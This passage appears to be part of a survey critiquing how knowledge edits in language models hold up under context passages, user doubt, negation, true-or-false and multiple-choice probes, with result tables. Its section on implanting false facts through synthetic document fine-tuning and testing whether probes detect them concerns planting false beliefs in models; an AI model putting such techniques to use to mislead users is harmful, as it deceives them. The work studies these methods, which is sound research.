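| Standard rewording | 74.7 / 2.2 | 78.2 / 2.0 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 97.9 / 9.8 |
| Blank to fill | 66.7 / 8.1 | 73.4 / 5.5 | 97.8 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 28.6 |
| Passage, then edit prompt | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 93.2 / 8.2 | 70.9 / 9.8 |
| Passage, then pronoun | 21.3 / 34.9 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 83.5 / 8.7 | 5.3 / 43.4 |
| Dialogue, then edit prompt | 56.7 / 20.0 | 81.6 / 9.7 | 93.6 / 7.4 | 69.8 / 9.5 |
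| Doubt prompts | 16.9 / 40.7 | 24.2 / 33.9 | 1.3 / 49.3 | 9.0 / 40.8 |

The passage lowers ROME's success by 44.2 points and MEMIT's by 18.7. Adding a second passage, about an unrelated subject, before the first lowers success by only another 4.0 and 1.3 points, respectively. Length alone therefore seems to have little effect on the success of either method.

The reversion rates should be compared with how often an unedited model would give the old answer to the same prompts. The editor KN provides an unintended control, because it worked on only 2.3% of edit prompts. After KN, the model gave the old answer on 32.8% of the standard rewordings, close to the 31.8% that Ma and colleagues measured for the unedited model on the edit prompts. With the passage in front, this rose to 50.8%. ROME's reversion rate of 26.3% is about half of this nearly unedited baseline, which is worse than it looks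 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The rise from 32.8% to 50.8% also suggests that the passage helps the model find the old answer. In one example, the edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The passage no longer contains the word "Persian", but it still mentions the Tehran University Press, and a model could work out the old answer from that alone. The probe represents someone who pastes in an article and asks about it. A failure shows that the edit was too weak to outweigh the article's clues, but it doesn't settle whether a model should let an edit outweigh them.

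Pronouns cause trouble more specifically because they replace the subject's name, which ROME's and MEMIT's keys depend on. When Ma and colleagues had the edited model restore the name before answering, ROME's success after a passage rose from 21.0% to 36.8%. When a second language model extracted the question instead, success rose to 67.0%. Many of these edits were still in the weights, but the pronoun had not triggered them.

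CounterFact may also be an easy test of such failures. Most of its subjects' Wikipedia pages get only a few hundred views a month, while subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets often get tens of thousands. Edits to the most viewed subjects still did well on the edit prompt, but on rewordings ROME's success was about 14 points below its average and MEMIT's about 11. Facts that people often ask about seem harder to edit reliably.

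### Doubting the new answer

Users also question answers that surprise them. Ma and colleagues wrote two prompts to test this case. Both begin with the edit prompt and the new answer, as though the model had just given it.

- The *rejecting* prompt says that this can't be right and that the answer is clearly "something else", then asks for the correct one.
- The *asserting* prompt says that the user is pretty sure of the old fact and asks for confirmation. It continues with a reply, "Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion", and asks for the answer again.

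The rejecting prompt represents a user who disbelieves the model without offering an alternative. The asserting prompt represents a user with outdated information, but it doesn't let the model decide whether to agree, which is the most important decision in a real conversation. The prompt already contains an apology conceding the point, so a model that continues it consistently has to give the old answer. Failure on this prompt shows that the edit cannot override an apology someone else wrote, which is much weaker evidence against the edit than the model backing down by itself.

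Ma and colleagues pooled the results from the two prompts. With every editor in the table above, the model gave the new answer at most 24.2% of the time, and with IKE, the most stable editor after a passage, it almost never did. IKE's reversion rate of 49.3% is about the same as that of the nearly unedited model after KN (49.1%). IKE's edit exists only as text in the prompt, so later text can easily contradict it. FT-M's success rate also falls, from 90.6% after a passage to 7.1% when the follow-up expresses doubt.

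An edited model that scores low under doubt may still contain the edit. When Ma and colleagues had the model first identify which fact the user was asking for and then answer, ROME's success under doubt rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. Adding related passages and dialogues to ROME's random texts raised its success with passages from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its success under doubt fell from 16.9% to 13.5%. Good results with context therefore don't predict how the model will respond when a user objects.

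In 2026, *The Anatomy of an Edit* tested the same prompts on 120 CounterFact edits and reported their results separately. SAKE and MEGA (the paper's own method) are *activation steering* methods. They leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's hidden states during use whenever a detector classes the question as being about the edit. The table gives each method's success rate.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: edit prompt | Rejecting | Asserting | LLaMA2-7B: edit prompt | Rejecting | Asserting |
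|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| IKE | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| SAKE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MEGA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The paper describes the asserting prompt as the stronger of the two. This holds for the first four methods in GPT-2 XL, but in LLaMA2-7B all four do better on the asserting prompt than on the rejecting one. LLaMA2-7B may take the rejecting prompt more literally and avoid the new answer because the prompt calls for "something else". Averaging over both prompts hides this difference between the models.

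Both prompts contain the new answer, so a model can also pass by repeating it. One variant of MEGA succeeded on only 15.8% of edit prompts in GPT-2 XL but on all rejecting prompts. Fine-tuning in LLaMA2-7B likewise did better on the asserting prompt (0.66) than on the edit prompt (0.45). If an edit fails on the edit prompt, its score under doubt means little, so an evaluator should count only edits that pass on the edit prompt.

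The near-perfect scores of SAKE and MEGA show that steering can override the surrounding text. They are weaker evidence that the model now treats the new fact as true, because a method that forces the output "English" whenever its detector fires would score the same.

### Ten challenges in a row

A user may object more than once. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents HalluEditBench, a benchmark that includes a test in which the model is challenged up to ten times, for example by being told that its answer to the original question is wrong. The benchmark covers three models and seven editing methods.

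Like QAEdit, the benchmark contains only questions that the unedited model answers wrongly. Huang and colleagues introduced this check because the unedited Llama2-7B already scored 47.4% on WikiData-recent, 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio, three common datasets for evaluating editing. They wrote new questions from Wikidata facts, discarded facts with several possible answers, and kept between 12,619 and 14,366 errors per model, of which about 2,000 per model went into the benchmark. Since accuracy before editing is zero, the efficacy score directly measures how many errors the edits corrected.

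FT-M scored about 100% on the older datasets but only around 60% on HalluEditBench in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Questions the model could already answer before editing cannot explain this drop, because a score of 100% on the older datasets would require FT-M to correct every wrong answer there too. The new questions may be harder to edit, or the two evaluations may have graded answers differently. Yang and colleagues showed that differences in grading can change scores by a similar amount.

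The check also changes what a failure under challenge means. When an edited model drops a CounterFact edit, it often returns to a true fact that was well established before the edit. In HalluEditBench, the model abandons a true answer, and the error that the edit replaced may never have been well established. The unedited models answered some of these questions correctly when Huang and colleagues asked them in another form. The test therefore resembles a user talking a model out of a correction, and is less informative about how well an edit suppresses a well-established fact.

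After each challenge, Huang and colleagues count how often the model answers "Yes", which affirms the corrected fact. In Llama2-7B, every method's score fell sharply as the challenges went on. In Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, ROME and MEMIT stayed almost level and fairly high. Since the editors and challenges were the same, much of the outcome must depend on the model. Llama2-7B may be more likely to change its answer when challenged, whether or not the fact has been edited.

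An evaluator can check this by putting the same ten challenges to facts that the model knew before editing. If the model abandons those facts just as often, its responses to the challenges don't show that the edit is weak. A second check should use challenges to which the correct answer is "No", since a model that always answers "Yes" would otherwise get a perfect score.

GRACE and ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without worked examples, had the highest efficacy scores but were among the least stable under challenge. ICE's instability matches IKE's collapse under the doubt prompts. GRACE probably fails for a different reason. A follow-up message, like the added instruction in Yang and colleagues' tests, may keep its codebook from responding. The model would then return to its error because the edit was not applied, rather than because of what the message said.

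### When the model examines the fact itself

A model may also question an implanted fact without a user's objection, for example while it reasons through a problem or reviews a text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose to measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They look at three properties:

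- *Generality*: the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny and challenge.
- *Internal representation*: the model's hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each fact was a story of several paragraphs with background and consequences. In one, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The facts range from plausible recent events to "egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

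Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting facts. For *prompting*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For *AlphaEdit*, they broke the story into single-sentence edits. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treat the fact as true. The researchers trained the model being edited on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, because without the marker and the web pages the edited model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

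The generality tests for the cake fact include writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In these tasks, a user relies on the fact without asking about it. A second model judges whether each response fits the false fact or the true one better, and skips unclear responses.

Prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the implanted facts, except for some of the egregious ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the implanted facts. A failure can mean that the model reverted or that it never connected the fact with the task, so the evaluator should also ask about the fact directly. The unedited model matters as a baseline. For events after its training cutoff, it often favored the false version, because the researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in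 Syria.

AlphaEdit's result should be read with some caution because the method is built for single facts, and Slocum and colleagues used it to convey a whole story in pieces. The fine-tuned model was trained on 40,000 documents containing the story. The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed false account, but it doesn't show how a single edit, such as changing Darrieux's mother tongue, would do in the same tests.

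Three tests check whether an implanted fact is robust. In the first, the system prompt tells the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asks it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model has to find the error in a text written as if the implanted fact were true. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the fact for four turns.

Under these tests, prompted models often gave up the fact. Fine-tuned models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to convince their opponent, though they did worse on the egregious facts. One fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Both the old and the new fact were available to that model, and the task determined which one it used.

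The system prompt is especially useful for testing whether an edit has displaced the old answer, because it doesn't mention that answer. A model that goes back to 350°F must have recalled the number or worked it out from other knowledge. The debate gives less clear evidence, since the opponent may state the true fact. The error-finding task tells the model that something in the text is false, so an evaluator should also give it accurate texts with the same instruction to see how often it reports errors that aren't there.

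Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none of them consistently weakened the implanted facts. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. The extra reasoning did not work as a fresh check because the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on.

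*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with document training by training the model on synthetic documents while the corresponding fact is in its system prompt. The implanted facts were more stable than with ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned them when a user pushed back over several turns. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning did better, but it used 10,000 documents per fact, compared with only 200 to 500 for the combined method, so the difference may come from the amount of training.

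To test whether a model represents an implanted fact as true, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states for ordinary true and false statements. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact, one true and one false. A pair counts as a success only if the classifier labels the false statement true and the true one false.

Facts implanted by prompting and by fine-tuning both passed this test in most categories. But prompted models gave up the same facts when challenged, so passing does not show that an edit is stable. The classifier may partly respond to what the prompt presents as true.

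A stricter test is whether *any* linear classifier can separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a classifier on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. It detected most of the false facts. Among the false facts implanted by fine-tuning, it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

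Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the classifier seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement sounded. The true implanted facts help control for this, because the model learned them from synthetic documents too. When the researchers left them out, the classifier detected the false facts about earlier events more easily. An evaluator using this test on an edited model should therefore include true facts implanted by the same method, or the classifier may learn to recognise traces of editing instead of falsehood.

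## Asking for the same fact in another form

Probes that add context or express doubt leave the right answer unchanged, but other probes change what the model has to output. They negate the prompt, ask whether a statement is true or false, or have the model answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. These probes test whether an edit does anything beyond making the new answer more probable as the next word.

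### Negating the edit and the test

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, PMET, EMMET and AlphaEdit, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, from each of four datasets: CounterFact, zsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact, which is, like CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false edits. They put "not" into the edit, the test, both or neither. Each of these four pairings has a two-letter name, in which the first letter describes the edit and the second the test (P for positive, N for negated).

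| Pairing | Sentence used for the edit | Test prompt | "English" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | right |
| PN | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | wrong |
| NN | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | right |
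| NP | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | wrong |

In every pairing, they count how often the model's output matches the new answer exactly. PP is then the ordinary efficacy score under a strict test. *Rectified efficacy* subtracts the rate at which the model gives the new answer where it is wrong:

$$\text{Rectified efficacy} = \text{PP} - \text{PN}$$

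Liu and colleagues also compute PP − NP, NN − PN and NN − NP, and average all four differences. The table gives MEMIT's results in per cent, with PP − PN in the last column.

| Model | Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 28.8 |
| Llama3 | zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama3 | MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 36.7 |
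| Llama3 | Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 43.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. This is fair for zsRE, where "not" makes almost no difference, but it doesn't fit Wiki-Counterfact. On that dataset, the nine methods in Llama3 give the new answer after "not" only 4.2% to 8.2% of the time, with rectified efficacy between 56.9 and 72.6 points. The paper describes error rates on Wiki-Counterfact as usually higher than on the other datasets, but its results for the negated test show the reverse.

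The Wiki-Counterfact results are not a full pass either. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the usual pairwise comparison, and after "not" the model edited with MEMIT still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 80.3% of cases. A model that applied both the edit and the "not" would favor the old answer. If the edit changes someone's mother tongue from French to English, for example, "not French" is correct. This is the only form of prompt in which the old answer isn't a reversion to the unedited fact. The model mostly stops producing the new answer on these prompts, but it seems to continue with something other than the old answer.

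The pairwise comparison also hides most of the effect on CounterFact. MEMIT scores 99.6% without "not" and 91.4% with it, a difference of 8.2 points instead of 28.8.

Rectified efficacy can be low either because the edited model gives the new answer almost everywhere or because it hardly gives it at all. Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT scores 8.0 on zsRE, giving the new answer 96.5% of the time when it is right and 88.5% when it is wrong. With a variant called MEMIT-LTI, the model scores 4.2 on Wiki-Counterfact, where the two rates are only 6.4% and 2.2%. Evaluators should therefore report both rates, not only their difference.

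### Whether unedited models understand "not"

Language models had trouble with negation long before anyone tested edits this way. Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that models of that time often completed a statement and its negation with the same word. If Llama3 has the same weakness, part of MEMIT's 69.4% comes from the model rather than the edit and would appear with any fact the model knows.

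Liu and colleagues do not run the unedited model on negated prompts. A useful control would be to give it "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and count how often it outputs "French", the answer it learned in ordinary training. Counting "English" would not help much, because the unedited model rarely outputs that answer for Darrieux anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited model gives its own answer 95% of the time after "is" and 60% after "is not". Its ordinary knowledge would have a rectified efficacy of 35 points, only slightly better than MEMIT's 28.8. If the unedited model instead gave its own answer only 5% of the time after "is not", nearly all of MEMIT's errors would come from the edit.

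The differences between datasets are another reason to want this control. With the same editor and model, the new answer follows a negated prompt 6.2% of the time on one dataset and 87.0% on another, so the wording of the prompts must matter a lot. zsRE's prompts are questions, which are awkward to negate. "What year was Panzer 58 not commissioned?" has countless correct answers, and a reader might well assume the "not" was a mistake and ignore it.

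### The shortcut hypothesis

Liu and colleagues explain these results by comparing edits to adversarial attacks, such as adding a little meaningless noise to a photo of a panda so that an image classifier labels it "gibbon". In their view, the edit is a similar shortcut that ties the last token of the subject's name to the new answer and makes little use of the words in between.

The NP pairing looks like the most striking evidence for this, but PN is closer to something a user might run into. After MEMIT edits Llama3 with "is not English", the model answers "English" to the plain prompt 81.5% of the time. MEMIT cannot express a denial. It takes "English" as the target and makes it more probable after a prompt that ends in "not". Its key is also the same for both sentences, since "not" comes after the name. NP therefore shows how little of the edit sentence the method uses, but nobody who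 wanted a model to stop saying "English" would edit it this way.

Comparing PP with PN tests the hypothesis. Adding "not" lowers the rate for MEMIT in Llama3 by 28.8 points on CounterFact and 71.3 on Wiki-Counterfact. It would make no difference on any dataset if the edit were a bare link from name to answer that nothing later in the model could override. If the edited layers return the same value with or without a following "not", the difference between PP and PN must arise later in the model. The results better fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the edit pushes towards the new answer whatever the sentence says and the rest of the model overrides that push on some prompts.

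Liu and colleagues go further and argue that precise editing conflicts with a full grasp of meaning, which would undermine the whole approach. Their experiments can't establish this, because they cover only locate-then-edit methods. To show that precision is the cause, they would need to test the same prompts with ordinary fine-tuning, with documents that teach the fact, and with facts from the original training. If the model also failed after "not" in those cases, the problem would not be specific to precise editing. Liu and colleagues are more cautious about success, saying that an edit could pass all their tests without relying on meaning.

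### True or false

For their other test, Liu and colleagues turn each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." They use a system prompt to instruct the model to act as a strict fact-checker, use only its own knowledge and reply with the single word "True" or "False". The accuracy is the share of statements to which the edited model answers "True". Each pair below gives the exact-match efficacy first and the true-or-false accuracy second, both in per cent.

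| Model | Editor | CounterFact | Wiki-Counterfact | zsRE | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | AlphaEdit | 95.6 / 76.5 | 65.4 / 65.8 | 94.2 / 70.9 | 91.4 / 33.5 |
| Llama3 | MEMIT | 98.2 / 64.6 | 77.5 / 60.9 | 95.4 / 64.4 | 96.7 / 32.8 |
| Llama3 | EMMET | 97.0 / 46.1 | 65.1 / 64.1 | 95.4 / 64.6 | 77.9 / 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | AlphaEdit | 86.0 / 31.2 | 42.0 / 16.8 | 82.4 / 47.3 | 14.2 / 16.8 |
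| Qwen2.5 | MEMIT | 93.4 / 37.3 | 58.0 / 13.6 | 96.5 / 48.8 | 69.9 / 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | EMMET | 87.5 / 27.0 | 10.8 / 14.7 | 84.4 / 45.6 | 38.2 / 74.1 |

In most combinations, accuracy is far below efficacy. Across all nine editors, it is higher in 5 of 72 combinations. In four of those, the difference is small or the editor's efficacy was already very low. The fifth is EMMET in Qwen2.5 on MQuAKE, where the edited model produces the new answer for 38.2% of the facts but labels 74.1% of the statements true.

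The correct answer is "true" for every statement in this test, so a model that always outputs "true" would score 100% and one that always outputs "false" would score zero. EMMET's 74.1% may come from a bias toward "true", perhaps because the edits damaged the model. Park and colleagues found that EMMET ruined Llama-3's general abilities after 1,000 edits. Accuracies near 30% could come from the opposite bias. Qwen2.5 accepts only 31.2% of AlphaEdit's CounterFact statements, while random answers would score 50%, so it is biased toward "false". Either it retains the old fact or a "strict fact-checker" tends to reject statements.

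The difference between the two models suggests that such habits matter. With MEMIT on CounterFact, efficacy is similar in both, at 98.2% and 93.4%, but Llama3 accepts 64.6% of the statements and Qwen2.5 only 37.3%.

The rule for excluding statements also lowers the scores a little. Liu and colleagues exclude statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, since the edit did not change the label. But they keep statements that it labeled true before and false after, so a statement already labeled true before the edit can count only as a failure. Suppose the unedited model labels 200 of 1,000 statements true. After the edit, it labels 480 of the other 800 true and still labels 140 of the 200 true. Excluding all 200 would give an accuracy of 480 out of 800, or 60%. The published rule excludes only the 140, which gives 480 out of 860, or 56%.

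An evaluator can tell a failed edit from a habit of answering "true" or "false" by also asking about the old answer. If the model calls "English" false and "French" true, it has reverted to the old answer. If it calls both false, it may simply reject most statements, and if it calls both true, its acceptance of "English" means little. A few statements about unedited facts, some true and some false, would show how the model uses "true" and "false" in general. Liu and colleagues consider the true-or-false test about as hard as completing the sentence, but they don't show this, and a small model may well be better at one than the other.

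### Choosing between the old and the new answer

A multiple-choice question gives the model both the old answer and the new one. For example, Gu and colleagues ask which fictional universe Superman belongs to and offer "New Gods", the unedited model's answer, and "DC Universe", the new answer. The model replies with only a letter. Another version adds an "uncertain" option. Gu and colleagues use *surface compliance* for cases where the model writes the new answer in free generation but doesn't choose it from the list.

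The main experiment tests three editors that change the model's weights, using 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The editors are AlphaEdit; RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to learn how to change the weights; and UltraEdit, which needs no training of its own. Gu and colleagues also graded the edits in three ordinary ways. The table shows these efficacy scores beside the rate at which each model chooses the new answer, in per cent.

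| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Judge model | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

Surface compliance, which Gu and colleagues describe as pervasive, varies a great deal between these editors. AlphaEdit's model chooses the new answer about as often as it writes it. If all the columns cover the same facts, between 0% and 20.6% of its edits can be surface-compliant, depending on how often it writes and chooses the new answer for the same fact. RLEdit's model writes the new answer for 72.5% of the facts but chooses it for only 41.9%, so at least 30.6% of its edits must be surface-compliant. For UltraEdit, the share is at least 21.2%.

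RLEdit's result is surprising because its edits look strong by another measure. Gu and colleagues compute the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one on the edit prompt. The average is 14.4 for AlphaEdit, 8.2 for RLEdit and 3.0 for UltraEdit. If these are natural logarithms, 8.2 means the new answer is typically more than 3,000 times as probable as the old one. Yet the model edited with RLEdit picks the old answer or "uncertain" more often than the new one. A large lead on the edit prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the model will choose when the question takes another form.

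The editors change different layers of the model, which may explain some of this. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit change layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. An early change at the subject's name leaves more layers in which the model can compare the edited fact with the options. A late change may act more directly on the next word, which helps little when the next word has to be an option letter such as "B". Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the same editor to other layers and repeating the multiple-choice test.

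Teacher-forced scores can be misleading. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit scores 74.2% with teacher forcing but 23.3% in free generation, and the old answer is still more probable than the new one, by an average of 7.3 in log-probability.

### Where the text and the table disagree

The paper's text states that models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit choose the new answer less often than the unedited model, but in the results above they choose it 8.2 and 3.6 points more often. The contradiction appears in both the conference proceedings and the version that Gu and colleagues posted in April 2026.

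Different sets of facts could explain it. According to an appendix, some experiments use only facts that the model got wrong in free generation but right in multiple choice, while a figure caption gives the opposite group. Neither description can be literally correct, because the model would by definition always choose the new answer on the appendix's group and never on the caption's.

Gu and colleagues may have split the facts by free generation alone. If they then compared the models only on the facts each one failed, the comparison would favour the unedited model. RLEdit fails on 27.5% of the facts, the ones where its edits did not work. The unedited model fails on 81.9%, including many facts that it has partly learned and might pick out of a list. An edited model could then score lower than the unedited one on its failures but higher on all the facts. This would reconcile the text with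 the table, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

The unedited model's rate is not very stable either. Across several wordings, it chose the new answer an average of 38% to 41% of the time with two options and 50% to 51% with an added "uncertain" option, compared with 33.7% in the main results. Changing the order of the two answers moved the average by only one or two points. Oddly, adding an option raised the share of the new answer, and the calculation may leave out the uncertain replies. These shifts in the unedited model's rate are as large as the disputed gaps, so the safest conclusion is that RLEdit and UltraEdit barely changed which answer the model chooses.

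### The same choice after a passage

Gu and colleagues then put a passage of about 60 words before the question. The passage either supports the old answer, the new answer or a third answer not among the options, or is unrelated to the question. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the new answer.

| Editor | No passage | Unrelated | For the old answer | For the new answer | For a third answer |
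|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.7 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 69.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

When given a passage supporting the new answer, the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit choose that answer 89% of the time, the same as the unedited model. They can still read the passage, find the matching option and give its letter. Their low scores without a passage are therefore much more likely to mean that the edit does not affect their choice than that it damaged their ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues instead attribute these models' many "uncertain" replies to damage.

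AlphaEdit's edits affect the choice most but also do the most harm elsewhere. The log-probabilities of the edited model's answers to unrelated questions moved by 6.3 on average, compared with 4.7 for RLEdit and 2.5 for UltraEdit. The AlphaEdit model's scores on tests of general ability worsened steadily as the number of edits rose to 20,000.

The prompt tells the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge, so a model that follows the passage is following instructions. AlphaEdit's drop from 79.4% to 5.9% therefore doesn't show that the edit failed completely. The unedited model behaves similarly with its original answer, choosing it up to 66.3% of the time without a passage and at most 11.5% of the time after a passage supporting the new answer. That is close to AlphaEdit's 5.9%, so the comparison gives little support to the claim by Gu and colleagues that edited knowledge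 is much more brittle than original knowledge.

An unrelated paragraph about a country house in Scotland cuts the unedited model's rate of choosing the new answer from 33.7% to 17.6%, and a passage supporting the old answer lowers it only a little further, to 14.0%. RLEdit and UltraEdit show the same pattern, so for these models most of the drop comes from having any passage at all. AlphaEdit's model, however, still chooses the new answer 69.4% of the time after an unrelated passage, so the content of the opposing passage does matter for that model.

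When the passage supports a third answer, AlphaEdit's rate falls to 53.6%, and the models choose "uncertain" more often if that option is available. Gu and colleagues call this a cognitive deadlock, but it is also a sensible reply. If a passage names Karl Ludwig Harding as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene and the options are Aubert, John Russell Hind and "uncertain", then "uncertain" fits the passage best.

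The asteroid example also shows that some of the old answers were only guesses. The unedited model answered "Aubert", but when Gu and colleagues asked it for a supporting passage, it described the asteroid, 14 Irene, as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. They tried to keep only firmly held answers by showing the model its own passage, asking again and dropping the fact if the answer changed. But a model can pass this check by copying the answer from the passage, so asking the question several times without the passage would be a better test.

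### Editing the same fact again

Facts can change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times. The first round inserted the true answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the true ones. The table shows how often the model chose the answer from the latest round, both with no passage and after an unrelated passage.

| Editor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 1, unrelated passage | Round 3, unrelated passage |
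|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 21.9 | 16.2 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated edits leave residues that permanently make the model harder to change. The drop in the second round is weak evidence for this, because the two rounds have different targets. The first-round answers are true, and the unedited model already chose them a third of the time. It probably chose the false answers of the second round much less often. To find out whether a second edit is harder than a first, the evaluator would have to edit the same false answers into a fresh copy of the model.

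Rounds 1 and 3 have the same targets, so they are easier to compare. AlphaEdit scores 22.6 points lower in round 3 than in round 1, RLEdit 14.1 points lower and UltraEdit 3.1. But by the end of round 3 each model has had 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and editors often get worse as edits accumulate, even when none conflict. A control could replace the second round with edits to 1,000 other facts and then repeat the first round.

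AlphaEdit's loss also depends on the prompt. After an unrelated passage, its model falls only from 69.4% to 64.6%. After a passage supporting the false answer from the second round, it does better in the third round than in the first (60.8% against 53.6%). If the conflicting edits had left a lasting effect, we would expect that passage to reveal it. The true answers had become harder to select when the question appears alone, but the experiment doesn't show that this change is permanent or that conflict between the edits caused it.

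### Describing the subject before choosing

A model that answers with a single letter has no chance to contradict itself. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore give the model two answer options and ask it to describe the subject before choosing one. Describing the subject might bring up facts that fit the old answer and lead the model back to it. The researchers also swap the order of the options and of the two instructions, so in some versions the model answers first and then describes the subject.

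In one example, the edit changes the sport associated with the halfback position from American football to association football, and the model edited with AlphaEdit has to answer before adding anything else. It chooses association football, then generates text stating that there seems to be a misunderstanding and that the correct answer should be American football. Scoring only the first answer would count this as a success.

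Li and colleagues measure such cases with a *self-refutation rate*. A judge model flags an output that states the new answer as true, later explicitly denies it, and does not return to it at the end. The rate is computed only over edits that the edited model states correctly when asked directly, so an editor can't lower its rate by failing to make the edit. The table shows results on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits for questions that combine two facts. Accuracy is the share of single facts that the edited model states correctly. AdaLoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, and CODE is the paper's own editor.

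| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Self-refutation | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 35.5 | 47.3 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 36.5 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 41.9 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |
| EMMET | 48.2 | 22.9 | 44.4 | 25.9 |
| WISE | 33.4 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 74.5 |
| CODE | 85.2 | 6.5 | 89.2 | 5.8 |

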